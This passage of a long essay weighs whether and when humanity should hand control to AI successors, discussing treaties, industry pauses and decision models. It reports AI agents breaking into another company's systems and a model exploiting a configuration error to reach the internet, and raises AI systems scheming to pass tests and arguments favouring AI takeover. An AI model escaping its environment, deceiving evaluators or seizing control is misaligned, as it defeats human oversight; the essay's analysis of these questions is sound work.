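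Shiller concludes that we should arrange our own extinction because the land, food and energy humans need could sustain more and happier artificial creatures. He rules out force and suicide. Instead, each generation could be smaller than the one before, and the last humans would have their artificial offspring for company. He leaves open whether this would be a duty, and claims only that it would be "the good and decent thing for us to do as a species."

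Shiller's argument is a challenge even for people who accept the procreation asymmetry. They may deny that there is any reason to create happy beings, but someone is going to live on Earth, and Shiller can ask why it should be the less happy ones. The choice resembles the one between a life of thirty years and a life of seventy. A defender of Frick's view who prefers the longer life needs a further reason to prefer human descendants. The wishes of living people might be that reason, and Shiller grants that reproductive autonomy may entitle us to go on having human children.

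He considers improving humans instead of replacing them, but he expects this to be harder than designing new minds from scratch, and improved humans would still need a lot of space and food. He also considers keeping humans for the sake of diversity, but thinks a token number in small communities would be enough. He thereby concedes that humanity need not die out. His argument also depends on competition for the resources of one planet. If successors could live around other stars, the resources that humans use on Earth would be a trivial share of the total, and humans would have much less reason to give way to them.

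Shiller's argument counts against permanent refusal, since he thinks creating successors would benefit every later generation. It counts much less against delay. His conclusion applies only once people can design creatures whose lives are significantly better than ours, and he calls it "a very reasonable stance" to doubt that we could ever know whether we had created minds at all. People who wait to find out are checking an assumption his argument depends on.

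### Whether creation can be undone

People who wait to create new minds forgo a benefit, but creating a mind is also hard to undo. Suppose engineers start a digital mind called Otto, who has a life worth living and wants to continue it. They can delete his program, but that would kill him. If they never start him, they harm no one and can still create him or someone like him later. Once he is running, decent people no longer have the option of doing without him, even though they could still switch him off.

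Parents are in the same position, and few people conclude that nobody should have children. But parents have a lot of evidence about how human lives go. The first people to make a new kind of mind would have very little, and they could make a million copies before discovering that it was unhappy.

Suppose a new kind of mind is equally likely to have a life worth 10 or a life worth −6. Engineers can create it now, or run a reliable test first with no downside. The table shows the average value of each choice on the total view and on a strict version of the procreation asymmetry, which counts miserable lives and ignores happy ones.

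| Choice | Total view | Procreation asymmetry |
|---|---|---|
| Create now | 2 | −3 |
| Test, then create only if happy | 5 | 0 |
| Never create | 0 | 0 |

Testing first is at least as good as the alternatives on both views. If the results are good, the total view then recommends creation, while the asymmetry is neutral. The −3 is too severe, though, because any child might turn out to be miserable, so the same reasoning would condemn ordinary parenthood. Pummer offers a softer view in *Future Suffering and the Non-Identity Problem*. He thinks the happiness in a possible life gives us a reason that permits us to create that life but never requires us to. We may be required, however, to create lives with less suffering rather than different lives with more, which could again be a reason to wait for better designs.

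People who accept both the person-affecting view and the procreation asymmetry should therefore agree that creating successors produces individuals whom we can wrong, while not creating them wrongs no one. Aaron's theory leads to a similar conclusion for different reasons. He holds that we have reasons to prevent what is bad for individuals but none to promote what is good for them, and he counts it as a misfortune when a life falls short of what members of its kind could have had. On this theory, engineers who started a mind that could live for a thousand years and shut it down after a happy month would inflict a great misfortune, while engineers who never started it would inflict none. This makes even pleasant trial runs objectionable, but it also leaves a loophole, since the engineers would be deciding what kind of being to make.

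A total utilitarian would deny that never creating successors is harmless. She could also make up for ending one happy life by starting another that is equally happy, so creating a mind would not commit her to preserving it in the same way. She might still worry that later generations would respect the claims of whichever minds came first, since a mediocre first batch of successors could then keep resources that would have supported much better lives.

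Epicureans, as McMahan describes them, hold that ceasing to exist cannot be bad for anyone, because nobody is left for it to be bad for. On this view, a painless deletion would have no victim. But an Epicurean could not object to delay on behalf of those who die during it, since their deaths would not be bad for them.

If the pattern account is right, running a stored program again brings back the same mind, so engineers who regret creating Otto can pause him instead of killing him. They would owe him a restart eventually, but they would have time to decide when. The pattern account therefore weakens both arguments, because it makes Otto easier to postpone and easier to switch off. If identity instead depends on one unbroken physical process, postponing Otto means that he never exists, and pausing him may kill him.

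None of this favors human control in itself. Humans who stayed in charge might still run billions of AI systems as assistants and researchers, and if those systems had experiences, they would have claims even if they were never given control. Delay avoids creating these claims only if people also refrain from creating such minds in the meantime.

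## Human control that is never given up

Humanity could keep control permanently without ever deciding to. Each generation might sincerely intend to decide later, then find a reason to leave the decision to the next, just as a couple who keep putting off having children may end up childless without ever having decided against it.

If humans never gave up control, they would have kept the option of handing it to successors but never used it. Someone who only wants humans to be free to choose might not mind, since every generation was free. But the future would look the same as if people had banned successors forever.

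The couple can also wait so long that they lose the choice, and so could humanity. How likely either outcome is depends on how long people intend to wait and what would end the wait.

### Treaties and slowdowns

Yudkowsky and Soares's draft treaty would be "of unlimited duration" under Article XV, but they do not seem to want it to last forever. In the Preamble, the parties affirm the need to prevent superintelligence "under present conditions," which implies that conditions could change. Bostrom notes that they also suggest creating a team of genetically engineered geniuses to help humanity through the transition. These geniuses would presumably have to grow up first, so the delay would last decades even if the work started now.

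Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky and Soares work, have drafted a similar agreement. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would postpone superintelligence until people had developed proper safeguards, which the researchers think could take decades. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), governments would monitor training runs that used more than 10²² computing operations and ban those above 10²⁴.

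A country could leave the treaty that Yudkowsky and Soares propose on 12 months' notice if it decided that extraordinary events had jeopardized its supreme interests. But during those months it would have to help inspectors certify that it could not build superintelligence after leaving. This makes sense if one country's superintelligence could kill everyone. It also means that a country could not regain the option to build superintelligence by withdrawing, and would in effect need the other parties to agree to lift the ban.

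Aguirre's limits on AI capability are also open-ended, and people could lift them after a global dialogue. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, asks for much less in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He thinks that "an extra year or two" before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used the time to make their systems safer. He wants companies to keep training models, but more slowly and with outside evaluators checking their work.

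In a sequel that November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable." He proposes instead that a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve future ones. The wait would end automatically unless a regulator extended it, whereas a treaty of unlimited duration continues until people agree to end it.

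In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026), who works at the forecasting group AI Futures Project, thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. He wants to pause AI research as soon as possible and then negotiate an international agreement. If China turned out to be determined to race regardless, he would resume research, but as slowly as possible without losing the race.

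### The pauses of 2026

AI companies paused some of their own work several times in 2026. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published in August, describes a two-week pause in one kind of training for its latest models. The company's largest planned training run was still on hold at that point.

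OpenAI paused again in September, after a research model exploited a configuration error to reach the internet. This pause has ended too, and The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that it resumed on October 1. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to escape from its research environments, and fixed the flaws they found. Two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, had found other weaknesses during an earlier review. OpenAI told them that it had patched the ones affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

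At the end of November, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models and moved the early training of its next model from November to January. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* describes the training delay as an extra six weeks for staffing and technical changes. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that no incident prompted the delay and that the company was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects. Both the pause and the delay were still in effect at the beginning of December.

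These pauses show that companies can stop expensive work, learn something useful and start again. But OpenAI was waiting for something fairly specific, such as a research environment that its agents could not easily escape, and it decided for itself when it had done enough. There would be no similarly specific test of whether AI systems would govern the universe well, and many governments would have to agree on the answer.

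The pauses also delayed AI by much less than their own length. Lifland estimates that Anthropic's six-week postponement would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, since other research continues, though he thinks his model slightly underestimates the effect. Anthropic has also promised, as an experiment, not to use each new frontier model to improve later models for the first 14 days. Lifland predicts that continuing this throughout the period of rapid progress would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks. Even Amodei's proposed 60 to 90 days would delay it by only about two months, so that measure alone would not provide the extra year or two.

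Häggström's *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026) compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. Häggström thinks Amodei is offering to slow down to 85 km/h, and wants him to stop the car.

Pauses this short are unlikely to become permanent. Companies lose money while paused, and Mathur reports Amodei's observation that the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. Governments have shown little interest in a slowdown either. Alberto recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that when Amodei first proposed one, President Trump rejected it on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins," and Chinese state media called it an attempt to hold China back.

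An effective worldwide ban would remove much of this pressure, because no company would be losing ground to rivals. OpenAI's decision to resume training after 11 days is therefore very weak evidence that countries would lift a ban after 50 years, though it doesn't show that they would keep it either.

### How the choice could close

The simplest way humanity could lose the option of handing over control is by going extinct first, for example in a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic. Bostrom expects this danger to grow as powerful technologies other than AI appear. He cites Leopold Aschenbrenner's suggestion that humanity is in a "time of perils," in which it can already build doomsday technologies but is not yet rich enough to spend heavily on safety. A delay that slowed economic growth could prolong this period.

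A lasting dictatorship would leave humans in control but take the choice away from nearly all of them. A dictator with obedient AI systems would need fewer loyal soldiers and officials than past dictators did, so she would be harder to overthrow. A ban could help her if she later took over powers its inspectors had acquired, though inspectors would need far less power to count computer chips than a dictator would need to rule the world.

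Handing control to AI systems could also produce a dictator. Bentham's Bulldog worries that companies or governments would build AI systems to serve their own narrow interests, and suggests requiring several companies' systems to agree on a plan before any of them gets power. So the risk of dictatorship is a reason not to delay only to the extent that handing over control earlier would reduce that risk.

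Entrenched values are harder to classify. People in 2300 would lose the option of a hand-over if censors prevented anyone from proposing one, but not if they thought carefully about it and turned it down, since that is a way of using the option. Most real cases would fall in between, where people could legally discuss a hand-over but any politician who supported one would ruin their career.

A ban could also create groups with an interest in keeping it. Inspectors' jobs would depend on it, and workers whom superintelligence would replace would have a reason to support it. The agency in charge would have a drug regulator's incentive to be cautious, because the public would blame it for any disaster it permitted but would seldom notice the cures it delayed. The agency could always ask for more evidence, since it would be very hard to prove that a system far more intelligent than its makers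 was safe.

MIRI modeled the first article of its agreement on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which came into force in 1970 with an initial term of 25 years. In 1995 the parties extended the treaty indefinitely. They had good reasons, but the extension made a temporary restriction permanent.

A ban on superintelligence that expired after 20 years unless countries renewed it would be less likely to become permanent, because its supporters would have to argue for it again. But every country would know when the ban might end, and some might spend the last few years preparing to race.

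A ban might also collapse long before it became permanent. In the published version of the MIRI agreement, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) think it would be technically sufficient today, but admit that better ways of developing AI could make it less effective. They also say the political will for it does not yet exist. If the ban collapsed, people might get superintelligence before they were ready for it, which is a different danger from never getting it.

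### A small chance every year

Suppose there is a constant chance c each year that the option of a hand-over closes, whether through extinction or through entrenched human rule. The probability that it is still open after n years is then

(1 − c)ⁿ.

If c is 0.1 percent, the probability after a century is 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90 percent. If c is 1 percent, it is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 percent. After a thousand years, the probability is about 37 percent at the lower rate and less than 0.01 percent at the higher one.

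A two-year slowdown leaves at least 98 percent at either rate, so humans would almost certainly still be able to hand over control after the delay that Amodei wants. After a centuries-long ban, they could easily have lost that ability.

Nobody knows what c is, and it probably wouldn't be constant. It might be low while the people who imposed a ban were alive and remembered that they had meant it to be temporary, and higher once everyone had grown up with it. If the two rates above were equally likely, the option would have about a 64 percent chance of surviving a century. If it did survive, the lower rate would then be about two and a half times as likely as the higher one, which would be somewhat reassuring.

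### Why Bentham's Bulldog fears a short delay

Bentham's Bulldog argues mainly about whether to hand over control, not when. He worries that blocking a hand-over in the short term lowers the odds of ever having one. This worry is serious because he thinks humans who stayed in charge would miss nearly all the value the future could contain.

He guesses that a future that follows a compromise among reasonable values would be worth less than a tenth as much as one that follows the right moral values. He expects a future under human control to follow no particular moral values, and guesses that it would be worth less than a tenth as much as the compromise. If both guesses are right, humans who kept control would achieve less than 1 percent of what was possible.

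The figures are so low because he thinks small moral mistakes lose a great deal of value on a cosmic scale. Unlike the total view, a *critical-level* view counts an extra happy life as an improvement only if its well-being is above some threshold. If the total view is right and the best use of resources is to create vast numbers of barely happy beings, a civilization that follows a critical-level view might achieve only about 1 percent of the possible value. The future that the total view considers ideal might be worse than nothing if a critical-level view is right.

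He does not think AI advisers would solve the problem. Many people who conclude that eating meat is wrong keep eating it, and he expects humans would likewise ignore an AI that told them to do something drastic about wild animal suffering. He compares a human veto over wise AI systems to letting an amateur veto Magnus Carlsen's chess moves.

But we know that Carlsen is better at chess because he wins. Ethics has no similar test, and Bentham's Bulldog admits that moral answers are harder to check than those in many other fields. If small moral mistakes lose nearly everything, AI systems that reasoned well but reached a slightly mistaken theory would lose nearly everything too. He thinks they have a better chance than we do, which may be true, but we still don't know how good their chances are.

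His view also contains a tension. He thinks humans will probably not make most of the important decisions in the distant future, because AI systems will be so much more capable that competition will favor relying on them. If so, a short delay can do little to prevent a hand-over. He could reply that what matters is which systems end up in control, and that delay might lead to control by careless profit-maximizers instead of wise AI. That is a serious worry, but it is a reason to use the time before a hand-over well, not to shorten it.

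### The time his conditions take

Bentham's Bulldog sets conditions for a hand-over that would take time to check. He wants AI systems to have a good record in low-stakes work, and he wants evidence that they are aligned, meaning that they have the values their makers intended. They should also have stable preferences, be good at moral philosophy, and be willing to revise their values in response to new evidence. Before they take over, he wants them to advise humans on high-stakes decisions for a period.

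It might take years to judge how well an AI had run a company, and longer to find out whether it changed its mind for good reasons. A scheming system would also try to behave well during tests. Bentham's Bulldog guesses that we will be able to verify alignment "in relatively short order" once we have advanced AI. Lifland doubts that we are only a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligence, even with AI systems helping with the research.

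Someone could agree with everything Bentham's Bulldog says about the value of a hand-over and still want to wait until AI systems meet his conditions. He has a better case against a ban on training, because he wants the systems to show immense cognitive superiority before they make most decisions, and a ban would stop anyone from building systems that could be tested for it.

In 2023, an open letter signed by Elon Musk, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and others asked for a pause of at least six months in training the most powerful models. Amodei did not sign it, as The Indian Express' *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race* notes. He thinks the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers, and that studying them would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

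A ban could therefore last forever because people could not learn enough under it to justify lifting it. Yudkowsky and Soares can answer that people should provide the extra understanding, which is presumably the purpose of their engineered geniuses. If even those geniuses could not learn enough, the ban would have no obvious end.

### Binder's rule

A delay can make a hand-over less likely to happen but more likely to go well. Suppose it lowers the chance that humans ever hand over control from 60 to 57 percent, and raises the chance that a hand-over would go well from 50 to 60 percent. The overall chance of a good hand-over then rises from 30 to about 34 percent. The delay is worthwhile because it raises the chance that a hand-over would go well by a fifth and lowers the chance that one happens by only a twentieth.

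Binder (2021), in a model that Bostrom summarizes, applies the same reasoning to the launch of superintelligence. Humanity faces some chance h each year of dying out from other causes, and a successful launch would end that danger. If P(t) is the risk that a launch at time t causes extinction, the probability of surviving until then and launching successfully is

e^(−ht) × (1 − P(t)).

Another year of waiting reduces the first factor by a proportion h, the annual background risk, while safety research increases the second factor, the chance of a successful launch, 1 − P. So people should stop waiting once the yearly proportional increase in that chance is no longer greater than h. If the chance is 80 percent and the background risk is 0.1 percent a year, another year is worthwhile if it adds more than 0.08 percentage points. If the background risk is 1 percent a year, it has to add more than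 0.8 points.

This is Bostrom's condition for individuals, with the risk of human extinction replacing each person's risk of death. Humanity is much less likely to die out in a given year than a person is to die, so it can usually wait longer. The table assumes the launch risk starts at 50 percent and falls by a fixed proportion each year.

| Background risk per year | Yearly fall in launch risk | Best delay | Risk at launch | Overall chance of success |
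|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10% | 38 years | 0.9% | 95% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 170 years | 9% | 77% |
| 1% | 10% | 17 years | 9% | 77% |
| 1% | 1% | launch now | 50% | 50% |

In this model, people should never refuse superintelligence permanently. If the background risk never falls toward zero, humanity will die out eventually, so even a launch with a 99 percent chance of killing everyone is better than waiting forever. But the model gives no weight to anything that happens before the launch. At a background risk of 0.1 percent a year, humanity would last another thousand years on average, and most people would want better than a 1 in 100 chance of survival before risking that.

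The rule can also guide a hand-over, with c in place of h, but it then assumes that everything is lost if the option closes. That is true of extinction. If the option closes because humans have entrenched their own rule, they still have a future of some value. Let S be the chance that a hand-over would go well, and let v be the value of a permanently human future as a fraction of the value of a good succession. If a failed hand-over is worth nothing, people lose only S − v when the option closes in this way, and another year of waiting pays if

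annual rise in S > c × (S − v).

Suppose S is 80 percent and c is 1 percent. If a human future would be worth almost nothing compared with a good succession, as Bentham's Bulldog believes, S has to rise by about 0.8 percentage points a year to justify waiting. If a human future would be half as good, a rise of 0.3 points a year is enough. If it would be at least 80 percent as good, people have no reason to hurry even if S isn't rising, because permanent human control would be no worse than an 80 percent chance of a good succession.

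## Comparing a hand-over now with waiting

Whether people should hurry a hand-over depends on how good a human future would be, how likely the successors are to be good, and how much people lose by waiting to find out. An example with invented numbers shows how these factors combine.

### A worked example

Suppose a future under good AI successors would be worth 100, a future under bad ones would be worth 0, and a future under human control would be worth 40. There is a 60 percent chance that the successors would be good. Handing over control now is then worth 60 on average, and never handing it over is worth 40. If people wait until they know what the successors are like, they can hand over control in the good case and keep it in the bad one. Waiting is therefore worth

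0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 40 = 76.

The extra 16 is the quasi-option value. It comes entirely from the bad case, where people who waited still have a future worth 40 and people who didn't wait have nothing.

Delay also loses some value. If the loss is a share d of the value of every possible future, waiting is worth 76 × (1 − d), which is more than 60 as long as d is below 21 percent.

On the impersonal view, people could wait more than a billion years before reaching this limit. This assumes that the only loss is the galaxies that pass out of reach, about one part in 5.5 billion a year.

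The limit comes much sooner on the person-affecting view. Suppose the future loses 1 percent of its value to people now alive, taken as a group, whenever 1 percent of them die. Waiting then stops being worthwhile after about 31 years at the present death rate of about 0.75 percent a year, or after about 9 years at the 2.5 percent that Bostrom assumes.

The 31-year figure is too high in one respect, because people now alive will die at a higher rate as they get older. If their death rate rises by 0.063 percentage points a year, as in the earlier illustration, the limit is about 18 years.

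In other respects the example overstates the loss. It subtracts the deaths from the value of a human future too, although most of the same people would also have died under permanent human control. If we count the deaths only when the successors are good, the limit on d rises from 21 to 27 percent. That allows 41 years of waiting instead of 31 at a constant 0.75 percent a year, and 12 instead of 9 at 2.5 percent. The example also assumes that a cure for aging arrives only with the hand-over, but people might get it from superintelligent systems they still controlled.

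The result also depends on the other numbers. If people were already 90 percent sure that the successors would be good, they should accept a loss of only about 4 percent to find out for certain, or roughly six years of deaths at the present rate. If bad successors would be worse than nothing, say −40, handing over now would be worth only 44, and people should accept a loss of up to 42 percent. If even bad successors would do as well as humans, people would have no reason to wait, because nothing they learned could change their decision.

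### If waiting teaches people little

So far waiting has always revealed the answer. Suppose instead that it has only a 25 percent chance of doing so, and that people who still don't know at the end hand over control anyway. Waiting is then worth

0.25 × 76 + 0.75 × 60 = 64,

and people should accept a loss of only about 6 percent. They reach this limit after about 9 years at the present death rate, or about 3 years at Bostrom's. If waiting reveals nothing, it is never the better choice, since people end up making the same decision with less left to gain.

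People don't have to fix the length of the delay in advance, though. They can ask each year whether to wait another. If they have a chance k of learning the answer during the year, waiting gains them 16k on average. If they lose a share r of the future's value in that year, it costs them about 60r. So another year is worthwhile if

k > 3.75 × r.

At the present death rate, waiting is justified only if the chance of learning the answer each year is at least 2.8 percent. At Bostrom's rate, the chance must be 9.4 percent. If lost galaxies are the only loss counted, a chance of one in a billion would be enough.

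### If the premises are too strong

The example also assumes that humans who wait can always hand over control later, and that nobody can undo a hand-over. The argument from reversibility looks strongest under those assumptions, so we should test it without them.

If there is only a 90 percent chance that a hand-over will still be possible after the delay, and humans otherwise keep control permanently, waiting is worth 0.9 × 76 + 0.1 × 40 = 72.4. The largest acceptable loss then falls from 21 to 17 percent. If humanity instead dies out in the other 10 percent of cases, it falls to 12 percent.

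If people have a 50 percent chance of undoing a bad hand-over, handing over now is worth 68 instead of 60, because half of the bad cases end with a human future. The largest acceptable loss is then 10.5 percent. This generously assumes that a human future is still worth 40 after a failed hand-over.

| Assumption | Hand over now | Wait, before losses | Largest acceptable loss | Years at 0.75% | Years at 2.5% |
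|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting reveals the answer | 60 | 76 | 21% | 31 | 9 |
| 25% chance that it does | 60 | 64 | 6% | 9 | 3 |
| Waiting reveals nothing | 60 | 60 | none | 0 | 0 |
| Answer revealed, 90% chance that the option survives | 60 | 72.4 | 17% | 25 | 7 |
| Answer revealed, 50% chance of undoing a bad hand-over | 68 | 76 | 10.5% | 15 | 4 |
| Answer revealed, both of these | 68 | 72.4 | 6% | 8 | 2 |

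Waiting is still better than handing over now under either change, but by a smaller margin. With both changes, waiting would remain better for up to about eight years at the present death rate, provided that people learned the answer by the end.

On the impersonal view, the risk of losing the option to hand over matters far more than the loss of galaxies. If the only risk in waiting is that permanent human rule closes the option, waiting remains better until the chance of closure reaches 44 percent. That chance takes 58 years to build up at a closure rate of 1 percent a year, and nearly 600 years at 0.1 percent.

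These figures fall sharply if a human future is nearly worthless. Bentham's Bulldog guesses that it would achieve less than 1 percent of what is possible. If we replace 40 with 1, learning the answer is worth only 0.4, since people who avoid bad successors still end up with almost nothing. It would take about 36 million years of losing galaxies to make waiting the worse choice, but only about a 0.7 percent chance of losing the option to hand over. That chance would build up in about seven years at the lower closure rate and eight months at the higher one. His fear of a short delay is therefore reasonable on his own figures. Someone who thinks a human future would be even a tenth as good as a good succession can be much more patient.

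### Learning by waiting or by building

People might be able to learn about AI successors by studying them before using them, or they might learn only by using them. Economists have examined a similar question about adopting AI in ordinary industries.

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model an economy whose industries can each switch to a new technology that grows faster than the old one. The technology may turn out to have disastrous uses. If it does, some of the industries using it will be unable to switch back. An industry should adopt it once

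yearly gain from adopting > yearly chance of disaster × chance of being unable to switch back × loss if unable.

Each year without a disaster is evidence that one is less likely, so the right-hand side shrinks. Industries should therefore switch in order of how much damage they could do, starting with the least.

In their numerical example, the new technology initially has a 20 percent chance of being disastrous. If it is, the disaster comes after 20 years on average, and half the industries using the technology cannot go back to the old one. By their formula, the 20 percent falls to about 8 percent after 20 years without a disaster and 3 percent after 40. The best plan takes about 40 years to reach full adoption if the new technology grows 0.6 percentage points a year faster than the old one, and almost 60 years if it grows 1.8 points faster.

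Acemoglu and Lensman conclude that people should adopt a better technology more slowly, for two reasons. They assume that a more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong. Also, when output grows quickly, most of the value lies far in the future, so people lose relatively little by starting a few years late. When the possible damage is smaller than what the technology produces, faster growth is instead a reason to adopt it sooner.

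The figures of 40 and 60 years are not estimates for a hand-over. Acemoglu and Lensman count output, so a delay in their model reduces the goods people get but causes no deaths. They also chose many of the numbers for illustration and warn that their conclusions depend on their assumptions.

One of these assumptions is that people learn about the technology's harms at the same rate however many industries use it, even if none do. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, calls this "lab learning" and compares it with learning by doing, in which people discover harms only by using the technology. In his model of learning by doing, if the technology is harmful, the chance of finding out equals the share of the economy that uses it.

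Suppose a technology yields a benefit of 1 in each of two periods, but has a 35 percent chance of being harmful, in which case it also does damage of 3 in each period. People who expect to learn nothing from using it shouldn't use it, because they would lose 0.05 a period on average. But if one period of use would show them whether it is harmful, and they could then stop, they should use it everywhere at once. They would still lose 0.05 on average in the first period, but would have a 65 percent chance of gaining 1 in the second.

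If people can't stop using the technology, adopting it everywhere is again a bad idea, because they would learn whether it was harmful only when they could no longer do anything about it. They do best by starting with a little under half the economy, which gives them a fair chance of discovering any harm while they can still protect the rest. More optimistic people should also hold back if they can learn by doing. If the chance of harm were 25 percent, they should leave out a quarter of the economy at first, whereas people who expected to learn nothing should use the technology everywhere.

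So learning by doing can be a reason to hurry even for someone who thinks a technology is probably a bad bet. But it is not a reason for a complete and irreversible hand-over, because people who handed over everything might learn a great deal about their successors but could not use the knowledge. It is a better reason to build advanced systems and give them limited responsibilities first, as Bentham's Bulldog proposes.

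People may be able to learn much of what they need to know about a system without releasing it widely. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) examine a middle course, in which developers first release a system to a limited number of users and a regulator uses the results to decide whether to allow a wider release or withdraw the system. They give the example of Anthropic's restricted release of its Claude Mythos model in April 2026. If a small trial reveals nearly as much as a full release, learning by doing gives people little reason to hurry beyond the trial.

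The regulator makes the decision because developers may be more optimistic about the risks than everyone else. The same problem would arise with a hand-over, because a company that stood to gain from it might be satisfied by evidence that left everyone else worried.

But a trial might not reveal what matters most. Guerreiro and his coauthors allow for harms that look different in the short run and the long run, so people remain somewhat uncertain even after a successful test. Gans warns that laboratory tests can miss how people will respond to a technology once it is widely used. A social media algorithm, for example, may look harmless at first and change people's behavior later. This problem would be extreme with AI successors, which might behave well only while humans could still stop them, or govern well for a century before their values drifted.

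Building systems to test them is also dangerous, because people might lose control of them before learning the answer. Suppose a ban on building would leave people with only a 25 percent chance of learning what successors are like, while building and testing would certainly reveal it. If we ignore other losses, the ban is worth 64, and the tests are worth 76 if people keep control. If losing control is worth 0, people should prefer the tests as long as the chance of losing control is below about 16 percent. If the chance is 20 percent, they should prefer the ban, even though they probably wouldn't learn what successors are like.

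### What exactly is asymmetric

Waiting has an advantage in the example under many assumptions, but the example doesn't show which difference between waiting and handing over now causes it. Advocates of caution describe that difference in several ways, some of which are wrong.

Waiting closes some options, because after a delay humans can no longer choose a future that includes the people who died or the galaxies that passed out of reach in the meantime. The simplest argument for waiting, that it keeps every option open, is therefore wrong.

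A short delay keeps most of the value. After ten years of deaths at the present rate, about 93 percent of people now alive would still be living, and almost all the galaxies we can reach now would still be within reach. But an immediate hand-over to good successors also keeps most of the value, and loses none of it to delay. So we have to compare what people lose by wrongly waiting with what they lose by wrongly handing over control.

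If they wait five years and learn that the successors are good, the delay will have lost them about 4 out of 100 at the present death rate. If they hand over control immediately and the successors are bad, they lose a human future worth 40. Because the second loss is so much larger, an immediate hand-over is the better choice only if they are more than 91 percent sure that the successors are good.

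This asymmetry is real, but it is a difference in how much would be lost. It shrinks as the delay gets longer, and it would disappear if a human future were worth very little. A mistake isn't necessarily the worse one just because it involves a hand-over.

#### Losses that people can stop

The losses from waiting also build up gradually, whereas a failed hand-over could lose everything at once. This difference matters even if the average losses are the same, because people can end a delay when they learn enough, or when they find that they aren't learning. If they are willing to wait up to twenty years and have a 10 percent chance each year of discovering the answer, they will wait less than nine years on average. They also don't have to decide at the start that waiting twenty years would be worth the losses.

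People get this benefit only if they can end the delay. A government that can lift its own ban in a week gets much more of it than one that needs a hundred other governments to agree.

Waiting now can also make it harder to wait later. Bostrom worries that if a pause comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse to pause later, when it would do more good. For someone who wants to keep options open, the timing of a delay therefore matters as well as its length.

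Waiting can also cause sudden losses, since a nuclear war during the delay could end humanity within hours. A hand-over could be gradual. If people gave AI systems control of one industry at a time, as in Acemoglu and Lensman's model, they could stop partway even if they could not take back the industries they had already handed over. Irreversibility is therefore a stronger objection to an abrupt hand-over than to a gradual one.

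The loss from delay is also gradual only for the population as a whole. A woman who dies in the third year of a delay loses all of her life that year, not 0.75 percent of it each year.

#### Losses to particular people

Many of the people who would die during a delay already know that they are likely to. This difference favors the critics of delay.

Someone who is certain to die before the delay ends would gain 60 on average from a hand-over now, while waiting gives her nothing beyond the time she already has. Everyone who survives the delay gains 16 by waiting. If we add up these gains and losses, the delay is worthwhile as long as at least 3.75 people survive for each one who dies, which is equivalent to the 21 percent limit.

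But some philosophers object to adding up different people's benefits. They would compare the dying woman's loss with each survivor's loss separately. Hers is 60 and each of theirs is 16, so her claim is stronger than any one of theirs, no matter how many survivors there are. On this approach, almost any delay would be wrong.

Taken strictly, the approach would also forbid a drug regulator from requiring a trial if even one patient would die waiting for the results, which few people would accept. Under a milder view, we would add up everyone's losses but give more weight to the largest. If the dying woman's loss counted double, there would have to be 7.5 survivors for each death, and at the present death rate the limit would come after about 17 years instead of 31.

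Bostrom gives a case that makes one possible defence of delay hard to accept, namely that most of the people who die during it will be old and have already had a full share of life. A ten-year-old and a twenty-year-old have the same genetic condition, which will kill them both at thirty, and there is only one dose of a treatment that would let one of them live to fifty. It seems wrong to say that the ten-year-old has a stronger claim to it merely because she has lived for less time.

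A failed hand-over would also kill or harm people we could name, since it might affect everyone now alive. But each of them faces only a risk, while the woman with a terminal illness is almost certain to die. That is a reason to do more for her during a delay, and perhaps to shorten it. It would be a reason for an immediate hand-over only if her loss always outweighed a risk to everyone else.

### The reversal test

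People may also favor waiting for a worse reason, simply because it leaves things as they are. Bostrom and Ord (2006), in *The Reversal Test*, define *status quo bias* as an irrational preference for an option because it preserves the status quo. In one of their examples, a survey of California electricity customers, some had very reliable service and others had less reliable service at lower rates. About 60 percent of the first group preferred what they already had, and fewer than 6 percent wanted the other group's arrangement. The second group was almost equally attached to its own arrangement.

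The *reversal test* is a way to detect this bias. If someone thinks increasing something would be bad, we ask whether decreasing it would be good. If she thinks that would be bad too, she has to explain why the present amount is about right. When something could take a wide range of values, it would be a surprising coincidence if the actual value were the best one nearby.

Bostrom and Ord designed the reversal test for proposals to make people more intelligent. We can also apply it to the share of important decisions that AI systems make. Someone who thinks this share should never rise, but who doesn't want it to fall, has to explain why the present share is ideal.

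This is a problem for anyone who defends permanent refusal, though not necessarily a decisive one. Bostrom and Ord accept that a change can be too risky or too expensive to be worth making, even if the present situation isn't ideal. They also admit that the test is less conclusive when the proposed change is very large, and handing over the whole future is about as large as a change can be.

An advocate of delay has an easier answer. She only has to think that people should learn more before making a change they can't reverse, not that the present share is ideal. This argument isn't among the four defences of the status quo that Bostrom and Ord consider. They discuss risk, but treat it as a matter of weighing possible losses against possible gains. In the worked example, an immediate hand-over passes that test because 60 is more than 40, but waiting is still better.

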